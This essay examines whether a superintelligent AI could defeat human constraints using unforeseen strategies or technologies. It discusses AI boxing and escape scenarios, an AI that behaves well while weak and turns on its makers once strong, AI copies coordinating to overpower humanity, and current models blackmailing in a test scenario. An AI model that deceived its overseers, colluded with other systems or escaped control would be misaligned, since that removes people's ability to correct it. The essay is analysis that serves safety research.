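# Could a superintelligent AI defeat human constraints with strategies or technologies nobody foresaw?

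## What the argument claims

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Several writers on AI risk argue that people could not reliably control such a system by restricting what it can do. They reason that people can only guard against what they think of, and that a superintelligence would think of more. Any restrictions people designed would therefore have gaps, and the system would find one. It might exploit that gap with a plan nobody had considered or a technology nobody had yet invented.

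No superintelligence exists as of December 2026. But the best AI systems can complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a full day. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI around 2028.

### Constraints, strategies and technologies

A constraint is anything people put in place to stop a system from doing something. There are four kinds:

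- a rule, such as an instruction never to move money without a manager's approval;
- a physical or software barrier, such as a computer with no network connection;
- a check by an overseer, such as a person or a second AI program that reads the system's messages and looks for signs of malice;
- a limit on resources, such as a cap on the computing power the system may use.

A system defeats a constraint when the outcome the constraint was meant to prevent happens anyway, even if the system never breaks the constraint's wording. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a hypothetical example in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* In the example, people seal an AI in an isolated software environment (a "box"), and the AI gives them the design of an attractive new device. Engineers build the device, which has a hidden side effect that the AI planned. The AI has then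 acted on the outside world without leaving the box, although the box was meant to prevent it from doing so.

The device in this example is a technology, meaning a new tool or method that somebody has to invent, build and get working before any plan can use it. A strategy is a plan that uses existing means, perhaps in a new combination. Bostrom also gives an example of a strategy. Human hackers routinely get into computers that have no network connection by deceiving people, for instance by posing as the IT department to get an employee's account details. A strategy like this may need only thought and someone to talk to, while a technology usually also needs materials, time and experiments.

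### Five premises

The argument is easier to test in pieces. It has five premises:

1. The system has options that the designers of the constraint did not consider.
2. The constraint blocks only the options that they did consider.
3. The system finds an unblocked option that serves its aims.
4. It can carry that option out before people respond.
5. Its aims conflict with the constraint.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 would be enough by themselves. If the system has a reason to get past the constraint, finds a way and is quick enough, the constraint fails, whether or not anyone foresaw that way. Premises 1 and 2 support premise 3.

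The best-known statement of the first premise is in Yudkowsky (2015), *Cognitive uncontainability*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He uses the title term for the situation in which "we can't hold all of an agent's possibilities inside our own minds". In Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already written that a superintelligence could devise "extremely clever but counterintuitive plans", which might even exploit undiscovered physical phenomena.

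Premise 2 is plainly true of a rule that lists forbidden acts, since the rule allows any act missing from the list. It is less obviously true of a barrier. Unplugging a network cable stops every attack that needs the cable, including attacks nobody has imagined. So premise 2 has to be checked for each constraint, because it doesn't follow from the fact that human designers have limited imaginations.

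Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats premise 3, where superior intelligence enters the argument, as nearly true by definition. He told Gizmodo that such a system, being more intelligent than every person, would find "some unknown unknown solution" to the goals people assign to it. But the definition covers only how well the system searches for a solution. Whether one exists depends on the situation, and in some situations there may be none.

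Yudkowsky makes a better argument in an essay that Gizmodo also quotes. When a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the same point about chess in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". It is a hard call to predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will play against a human, but an easy call to predict that it will win. They argue that a superintelligence's victory over humanity is also an easy call, even though nobody can name the strategy it would choose or the technologies it would invent.

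Both comparisons show that one can foresee a result without foreseeing the steps, but they assume that the steps are available. The friend reaches the airport only if some road there is open, and a constraint is an attempt to close the roads. A chess game starts with equal forces, whereas the designers of a constraint try to start with as large an advantage as they can. The analogies would settle the question if we already knew that the AI had a way past the constraint, which is what premise 3 asserts.

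On premise 4, Yudkowsky warns in *AGI ruin* that events will not by default unfold on "a timescale that makes it easy for us to react". Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky's book with Soares in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports their argument that the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons typically fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. A strategy that runs entirely inside computers could proceed at something like that speed, but a new weapon has to pass through laboratories and factories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to shorten that stage a great deal by simulating experiments and using its first real ones to build faster tools. Kraus grants that the gains could be very large but still finds it unclear how quickly novel weapons would follow. Premise 4 is therefore easier to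 defend for strategies than for technologies.

Premise 5 is an assumption from a separate debate about what goals AI systems will have. Saying that a machine has a goal here means only that it behaves as if it wanted something, the way a chess program defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win. The premise usually rests on two ideas from Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. For example, a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to want more computers, and a cap on its computing power would be in its way even if it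 had no hostility towards people. But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and does not establish how likely a conflict is in systems that people have trained and tested. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very likely, because training shapes an AI's goals only indirectly, much as evolution shaped human appetites. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, try out test cases and make changes. A system for which the premise is false may have many unforeseen options but no reason to use them against its constraints.

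### Two conclusions

Writers draw two conclusions from these premises. The strong one is that a superintelligence will defeat the constraints people place on it, and the much weaker one is that nobody can be confident the constraints will hold.

It is easy to move between the weak and strong conclusions without noticing. In his TED talk, Bostrom first says that we should not be confident of keeping a superintelligent genie in its bottle forever, which is the weak conclusion. His next sentence, "Sooner or later, it will out", is the strong one. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is more careful, at least in the passage that appears as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. There he lists several strategic reasons why an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on its makers once it is strong, and adds that "it would be hubristic to suppose that we could anticipate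 all of them". He is claiming that human foresight is limited, without predicting that the AI will win.

Yudkowsky usually defends the strong conclusion. He writes in *AGI ruin* that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs", partly because the human operators "are not secure systems". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) He doesn't claim that anything he lists is impossible in principle, and he thinks people could make such systems safe if they had a century and unlimited retries. But he denies that they will do it in time and on the first try that matters. He and Soares go further in passages Kraus quotes, comparing humanity in such a conflict to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military" and predicting that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth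 will die.

The strong conclusion requires premises 3, 4 and 5 all to be true of the whole set of constraints in force, since a system that gets past one constraint may be stopped by another. Doubts about each premise therefore add up. Someone who gives premise 3 a 90 percent chance, premise 4 a 90 percent chance if premise 3 holds, and premise 5 a 90 percent chance if both hold should put the chance of defeat at about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is alarming but too low to justify saying that a superintelligent AI "will" defeat human constraints.

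The weak conclusion requires only that nobody can rule the premises out. Anyone who is confident that a constraint will hold needs good grounds for rejecting at least one of premises 3, 4 and 5. Premises 1 and 2 explain why such grounds are hard to find, because designers cannot inspect options they have not thought of. How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. If each of the three premises has only a 30 percent chance of being true, calculated conditionally as before, the chance of defeat is 2.7 percent. Many people would accept that risk in an ordinary business venture, but Kraus, who is not persuaded by the book's thesis, says that even a small chance of human extinction is arguably too high.

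Over a long enough period, the weak conclusion can come close to the strong one, which may be why Bostrom says "sooner or later". If a constraint has a 1 percent chance of failing in any given year, the chance that it fails at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. The risk could fall if people find and repair weaknesses faster than the system finds new ones, or rise as the system improves, and the premises do not establish which to expect.

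Critics of the strong conclusion mostly dispute the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as a human is to a mouse, he argued, but perhaps it would be as an elephant is to a mouse. Kraus makes a more practical objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an AI named Sable that overcomes one obstacle after another. He points out that each obstacle is also a place where people could have stopped it, with better security at AI companies and biology laboratories or with closer monitoring. Neither objection refutes the weak conclusion. Davis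 shows only that greater intelligence might not bring greater power, and Kraus himself thinks it far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

Bostrom's own response is to work on premise 5. He does not expect any box to hold forever, so he argues in the talk for building a superintelligence that shares human values and is therefore still safe when it gets out.

### Karnofsky's version

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a version of the argument that does not depend on superintelligence. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he recaps what he calls the "standard" argument, in which an AI with abilities far beyond ours out-plans humanity and invents overpowering weapons. He then asks instead what would happen if AI systems were only about as capable as people.

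Karnofsky's answer depends on how many copies of an AI system could be run. Developing a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky takes his cost estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and supposes that the first system able to do roughly any intellectual job a human can do arrives around 2036. Whoever built it could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run further copies. They could also recruit human allies and acquire property where nobody could easily shut them down. He thinks they could then overpower civilisation by building military equipment in quantity, getting into computer systems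 everywhere, developing new weapons, or some mixture of these. Only the third route requires new technology, which researchers of human ability could develop.

This version does not need premise 1. Karnofsky thought of every step and published the list, so none of it is unforeseen. He claims that foresight would not save us, because people might know what the copies could do and still be unable to block so many of them at once. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4 and on whether people would act on early warnings. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since in civil wars and revolutions people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success.

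He also assumes more than the standard argument does. He stipulates premise 5, asking the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that try to overthrow humanity, and he also supposes that the systems coordinate with one another. The second supposition matters a great deal because several hundred million copies working at cross purposes would be nothing like an army. Kraus raises this possibility against Yudkowsky and Soares, suggesting that billions of other capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to collude with each other and leave humans out, because nobody would know how to keep them on the human side. Kraus thinks this may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and that it might not have to be done perfectly to prevent widespread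 collusion.

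## Options that designers cannot list in advance

Premise 1, that the system has options the designers of a constraint did not consider, seems easy to accept, since people who design locks, tax codes and software constantly overlook things. The premise is more worrying if the designers could not have found the missing options even with more time and help. Whether they could have depends on what they lacked, which may be the capacity to search through a huge number of possibilities or knowledge of how the world works.

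### Ordinary and strong uncontainability

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a particular domain, such as chess or persuasion, when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A good chess program is uncontainable to a novice, who knows every rule and can list every legal move but cannot follow all the sequences of moves among which the program chooses. Nothing in those sequences goes beyond what the novice knows, so if someone wrote out a forced win with an answer to every defence, a patient novice could check it on a board.

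An agent is strongly uncontainable if it has strategies that people would not recognise as workable even after seeing them, because they lack the facts on which the strategies rely. Yudkowsky gives the example of cooling a house in the 10th century. Someone living then would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But they would see no reason to build an air conditioner from a blueprint, even if they had drawn it themselves by luck, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

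Extra reviewers, extra time and faster computers all help against an agent that merely searches better than people do. They help much less against a strongly uncontainable agent, because reviewers may read its dangerous plan and approve it. Human review of an AI's proposals works as a constraint only when the reviewers can tell which proposals would do harm.

No agent is uncontainable at everything. A superintelligence could do no better than draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who has learned to play perfectly. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on the AI safety reference site Arbital, explains this using the idea of a rich domain, in which more thinking keeps improving on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because anyone can explore it completely. A problem also isn't rich if its one good solution is out of everyone's reach and all other attempts are equally useless. A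 combination lock is roughly like this. A guess with one wrong digit does no more to open the lock than any other wrong guess, so greater intelligence doesn't help someone who can only enter numbers.

Designers could therefore make premise 1 false, at least in principle, by confining a system to a domain that is small or flat enough. But the computer running the system is still part of the wider world, which includes people. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect tic-tac-toe player might beat a human after all if it could turn its own transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Arbital counts human psychology as a rich domain, so an AI that can send someone even a short written message is already operating in one.

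### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and dismissed options

An option is unforeseen if the designers did not consider it. It is unforeseeable if, with the knowledge they had, they could not have found it or seen that it would work. A surprising option may be neither, because the designers may have considered it and judged it too unlikely to guard against.

Suppose a company locks the door of its server room and forgets that someone could climb in through the ceiling. The company did not foresee that route, but a careful inspector would have found it. Nobody in the 10th century, however, could have foreseen the air conditioner. Chess differs from both cases because a player can list every possible next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a position with 20 legal moves. A player who knows nothing else can give each a 5 percent chance, and the opponent's next move will be on the list. The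 player may still lose to a move they had listed but thought poor.

These failures need different remedies. More inspectors help with the ceiling, and better probability estimates help with the chess move. Neither would have helped a 10th-century ruler write a law about air conditioners, although a law against cooling houses by any means would have covered them.

Strictly speaking, premise 1 covers only options that the designers did not consider. But a system can get past a constraint just as well with an option they considered, dismissed and left unguarded. Strong uncontainability makes it harder to separate the two kinds of option. Reviewers who see the blueprint of a new device and find no use for it have, in a sense, considered the device and dismissed it because they lacked the facts.

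One ordinary oversight, of the kind an inspector might have caught, is enough to make the premise true, without anything as dramatic as the air conditioner. The stronger claim matters when someone proposes to fix the problem by thinking harder.

### Surprise without superior intelligence

Yudkowsky notes that an AI less competent than humans overall could still produce strategies they did not expect, by searching a part of a rich domain that humans find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are examples of this. A program that tries millions of designs without skipping the ones that look silly to people will sometimes find that one of those works.

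This makes premise 1 easier to defend, because it can be true of systems far short of superintelligence. It also makes the premise less alarming by itself, because an unpredictable opponent can still be easy to beat, as a player who moves at random is. A system would threaten a constraint if it could both find unforeseen options and tell which of them serve its aims, which is premise 3.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

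Science fiction writers discovered early that it is hard to portray minds smarter than their own. Vernor Vinge once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty is now named after Vinge. It also applies to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers knew that it would try to win, but to build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up knowing its moves in advance.

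Arbital uses an imaginary second player to show how odd this knowledge is. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent estimates the probability of every legal move. The second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The human's forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but the human should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue.

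RandomBlue and Deep Blue differ when they make a move that the human thought unlikely. If RandomBlue makes one, it has probably picked a bad move by chance, so the human's prospects improve. Deep Blue picks the move that it estimates gives it the best chance of winning, so if it makes a move that looked poor, it has probably found an advantage that the human missed, and the human's prospects get worse. A forecast of the individual moves therefore leaves out the human's knowledge that Deep Blue selects moves for their results. This gap would disappear if the human had enough computing power to work out where every sequence of moves would lead.

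In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what such knowledge amounts to. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, and he would predict the same move for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better still has definite content, because it implies that the game will probably end in a position where Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against it.

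To make this kind of prediction, he needs to know what the agent wants and that it has enough ability and knowledge of its surroundings to get it. A commenter on the essay argued that this is not strange. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat adjusts the heating as the weather changes.

All this helps the argument about superintelligence in one respect. The argument is not flawed just because nobody can tell a sceptic exactly how the system would get past a constraint. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the steps are what the book calls a "hard call", because small changes in circumstances could alter them completely.

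We can be confident that Kasparov will win because he has a long record of games against strong opponents. But no superintelligence has a record against human constraints, so anyone who predicts that one would defeat them has to extrapolate from the records of other agents in other contests.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to turn the intuition about smarter agents into a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

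1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts step 1, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof shows only that there is at least one decision the person can't predict, not that every decision is unpredictable. When a chess program has only one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict it without being as good as the program. Step 4 works only if the person matches the system on all its decisions, including the difficult ones. The proof doesn't identify which decisions are unpredictable, and a designer needs to know whether they include the ones that matter to the constraint.

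Steps 3 and 4 also depend on how the person makes the prediction. Someone with a second copy of the system could run it in the same situation to see what it does. If the program is deterministic and the situations are identical, the forecast will be exact, and making it will require no special intelligence. Yampolskiy could answer that the person is borrowing the copy's intelligence. That is fair, but the result then applies only to unaided people. Running the copy also carries some risk, because the test gives the system a chance to act. Speed raises a similar problem. If a person could work out in a year what the system decides in a second, the two would make the same decisions, but few people would call them equally intelligent.

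Yampolskiy himself does not claim that prediction is hopeless. He allows that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, and he reviews several proposals about what people could foresee:

- Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour.
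- The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least exclude some possibilities, for instance those that the laws of physics forbid.
- The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied simple computer models called cellular automata, in which nobody can find the detailed outcome without running every step. They found that some of these models are nevertheless predictable on a larger scale, once one ignores the small details.

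Kinds of behaviour may also be predictable. A thought experiment on Arbital describes people finding a huge alien machine whose purpose they do not know. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently and therefore served some goal.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, point out that ensuring safety requires predicting whether an AI system's behaviour will tend to lead to acceptable outcomes. It does not require predicting every output, which would defeat the purpose of having the system. Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out predicting outcomes in this general way. He concludes that unpredictability makes a 100 percent safe AI impossible forever, but to reach that conclusion he would also have to show that at least one of the unpredictable decisions could lead to harm. A superintelligence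 that chose unpredictably among a million harmless actions would be consistent with his proof and still be perfectly safe.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that predicting outcomes may be impossible too. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will conclude before it has weighed the reasons. If someone had a method for predicting whether a very intelligent system would act safely, the method would have to be simpler than the system to be of much use. A sufficiently intelligent system could then run the method itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such method can exist.

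Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they cannot derive the assumption from first principles, and it looks too strong to hold for every decision. Most people can be nearly certain, without weighing any reasons, that they will not set fire to their own house tonight. The argument also rules out only certainty, so forecasts could still be very reliable. And it applies only to predictions that depend on what the system decides. If the walls of a cell are thick enough, we can predict that a prisoner will still be there tomorrow, whatever the prisoner decides overnight. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves criticise a more general impossibility result in computer science for proving too much, since a parallel argument would apply to calculators, and engineers build reliable calculators anyway.

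### How much of the world is still unknown

These arguments about prediction do not show that a superintelligence would have options as far beyond us as the air conditioner was beyond people in the 10th century. Whether it would depends on how much people still do not know. Yampolskiy quotes four arguments from Arbital, two for expecting such options and two against.

One argument that designers cannot list every option in advance starts from domains that people only partly understand. Human psychology is very complicated, and many of the tricks people have found for exploiting it came as a surprise, so it is reasonable to infer that others remain undiscovered. But a surprising trick is not necessarily incomprehensible. Most confidence tricks are easy to understand once somebody explains them, and a bank that has heard of one can warn its staff. Past tricks are therefore good evidence that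 there are options nobody has foreseen, but much weaker evidence that there are options nobody could foresee.

The other argument is historical. People in the 10th century could not have set limits on what the 20th century would be able to do, so we should not assume that our generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe. That doubt is fair, but people in the 20th century had much the same brains as those in the 10th. Their advantage was a thousand years of accumulated discoveries, many of which came from experiments. The comparison therefore shows how much extra knowledge can do, but not how quickly extra intelligence could obtain it. It is also a poor guide to subjects where we now have a different kind of knowledge. For example, engineers now have a tested theory of heat from which to work out what a cooling machine can and cannot do, which nobody had in the 10th century.

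People understand some domains well enough to place limits on what even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could do in them. Chemists can be confident, for example, that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. An atom is lead because of the number of protons in its nucleus, and chemical reactions don't change the nucleus. This limit holds however clever the chemist is, but it rules out only chemical methods of making gold. A particle accelerator can turn tiny amounts of lead into gold by knocking protons out of the nucleus. A medieval king who had somehow proved that no chemical recipe for gold existed, and who relied on that proof to protect the value of his coins, would still have been wrong to think that he had covered every possibility.

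*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case about energy. It argues that the physics of producing energy is so constrained and well understood that a superintelligence would probably build something humans had at least considered, such as fusion power or superconducting power lines. If this is right, few energy technologies would be wholly unforeseen. They could still surprise people, who might have considered fusion without knowing how to build a cheap reactor or expecting anyone to build one next year.

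The second argument against uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived here. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that even the most advanced agents cannot travel this way. It is weak partly because there may be no aliens, in which case we cannot infer anything from their absence about what technology can do. The argument also applies only to technologies whose use would be visible across interstellar distances, which excludes a new way to deceive a guard or a new kind of computer virus.

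The likelihood of strong uncontainability varies by domain, so for any given constraint it depends on the domains in which the constraint has to hold. A rule that relies on a human reader to spot manipulation has to hold in psychology, where knowledge is patchy, while a thick wall has to hold mainly in the physics of ordinary materials, where knowledge is very good. Even with the wall, designers have to notice every domain involved, including the psychology of anyone who has a key.

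### The objection that the argument cannot be tested

The claim that a superintelligence would have strategies nobody can foresee may seem impossible to disprove. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, raise a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence from a superintelligence. But they call a theory about how AI systems develop "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems.

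Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that training gives AI systems alien motives, which belongs to premise 5. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight because companies train their models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the suspicion is implausible. They also dispute the claim that humanity will get only one try. They expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can see what goes wrong and correct it.

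A third complaint, about unforeseen strategies, is easy to construct. Whenever someone proposes a constraint, a pessimist can reply that a superintelligence would find a way around it that no human can name. The pessimist can say this of both an excellent constraint and a hopeless one, so the reply doesn't help anyone judge which is better.

We can test the prediction "this system will get out of this box" even if nobody can name the strategy the system would use, because anyone can check whether the constraint held. "Kasparov will win" is testable in the same way, although it mentions no moves. But a test with a real superintelligence might come too late to be useful, so Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions about earlier systems.

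S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the claim about motives cannot yet be tested on today's models. No known model could survive without human help or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying, and its failure to try is little evidence of what a stronger one would do. This is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to the bad behaviour by current models, such as blackmail in a test scenario, that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in support of their view. That behaviour may also be little evidence of what stronger models would do.

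The optimistic forecast has the same weakness. Someone who expects constraints to hold against a superintelligence and someone who expects them to fail may agree about every system that exists today. If so, no present observation favours either view, and the optimist can't refute the pessimist by pointing out that the pessimist's view is untested. The lack of a test undermines great confidence on either side. It therefore damages the strong conclusion much more than the weak one, which is a claim about how little anyone can be sure of.

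Unlike the claim about motives, Premise 1 makes predictions about weaker systems, so it can be checked against existing programs. If it is true for the reasons Yudkowsky gives, AI programs should regularly find options that their designers and the best human experts had not considered when they work in rich domains, but not when they work in domains that people have explored completely. If capable programs had spent decades on rich problems and produced only options that experts already knew, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

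## What AI systems have discovered that people had not

Programs far weaker than a superintelligence have already found things that experts missed, first in board games and more recently in mathematics and cryptography. The implications for human constraints depend partly on how the programs made these discoveries. Some reach new results with known methods by searching faster or for longer than people can. Designers can prepare for that by leaving a safety margin, just as engineers build a bridge to carry several times the expected load. A program that finds a new method is more troubling, because designers will have based their margin on the methods they knew.

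### Board games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge than professionals normally would at that stage, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo partly on human games, so the program could estimate how likely a person was to play each move. Its estimate for this one was about 1 in 10,000. The stone proved well placed for later fighting, and AlphaGo won the game and then the match, 4–1.

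Lee could have listed AlphaGo's move 37 along with every other legal move, so strictly speaking it was not an unforeseen option, but professionals had learned to dismiss moves of this type. They soon came to admire it, whereas people in the 10th century would not have understood an air conditioner. AlphaGo also overlooked strong moves. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as improbable as move 37, and AlphaGo went on to lose.

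In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much human Go players had been missing. They used a superhuman Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, comparing the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of professional play hardly changed for decades, then rose clearly once superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also began to play more moves with no precedent in the records, and these new moves became associated with better play than before.

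A Go program scored the moves, so players could have raised their scores just by memorising what programs do. Even so, a professional who copies these programs well is probably playing better, because they beat the best human players. For premise 1, the most important finding is that scores stayed flat for a long time before 2016. Professionals had left many good moves unexplored, and they improved soon after they had a stronger player to learn from.

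In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn some chess concepts from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if a second program could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Then they turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's answers to another, and then solved a set of new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first.

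The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The team had also discarded the concepts a second program couldn't learn, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts but doesn't show how many are beyond them. The discarded concepts are the place to look for strong uncontainability in chess.

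### Two mathematical problems

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same, except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. The determinant can be computed with a shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed grows only moderately as the grid gets bigger. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. In his blog post *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in his field "for now".

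A day later OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about walking along the edges of a solid with flat faces, such as a cube, but in many more than three dimensions. It held that a fairly short walk always connects any two corners, even when the solid has a great many faces. The disproof showed that on some solids the shortest walk between two corners is far longer. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts this as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI solved the other at the same time, with a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of simple numerical limits.

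Both results are good evidence for premise 1, since many able people had worked on the problems for decades. They also show why it is risky to judge a barrier only by the attacks one knows, because ruling out the obvious approach reveals very little about the others. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programmes, moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a solid. The disproof means that it must sometimes take a very long time, whatever rule it uses to pick the next corner. Yet there is an algorithm that is always efficient, and it cannot work simply by following those edges.

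It is harder to say whether the methods were new. Both companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and the Hirsch disproof has passed the same kind of check. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but specialists have to judge how far its ideas depart from earlier work, and by early December they had had less than two weeks to do so. The two companies' systems produced proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time, which hints that anyone who searched the existing literature well enough could have found the necessary ideas, although both systems might have invented something.

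Experts also disagree about what the results make possible. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote on his blog that week that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP, an even more famous conjecture, "is not far". Fortnow, in his December post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, sees no good approach to it. If the new proofs contained a method that clearly worked on related problems, experts would probably disagree less.

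The proof checker Lean also weakens the comparison with the air conditioner. Mathematicians can use it to confirm that a proof is correct before they understand it, so they can recognise a successful strategy without sharing the AI's knowledge. Few constraints outside mathematics have a comparable checker.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption is the closest existing case to what the argument describes, because knowledge that its designers lacked has now weakened some of it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A few methods are provably secure, but the ones that protect most internet traffic depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and nobody has proved that a quick solution is impossible. Cryptographers trust a method because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. Their estimate of its strength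 is therefore based on known attacks, and to that extent premise 2 is true of encryption.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two early results that researchers obtained using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers substantially weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, and the AES result sped up an existing line of attack.

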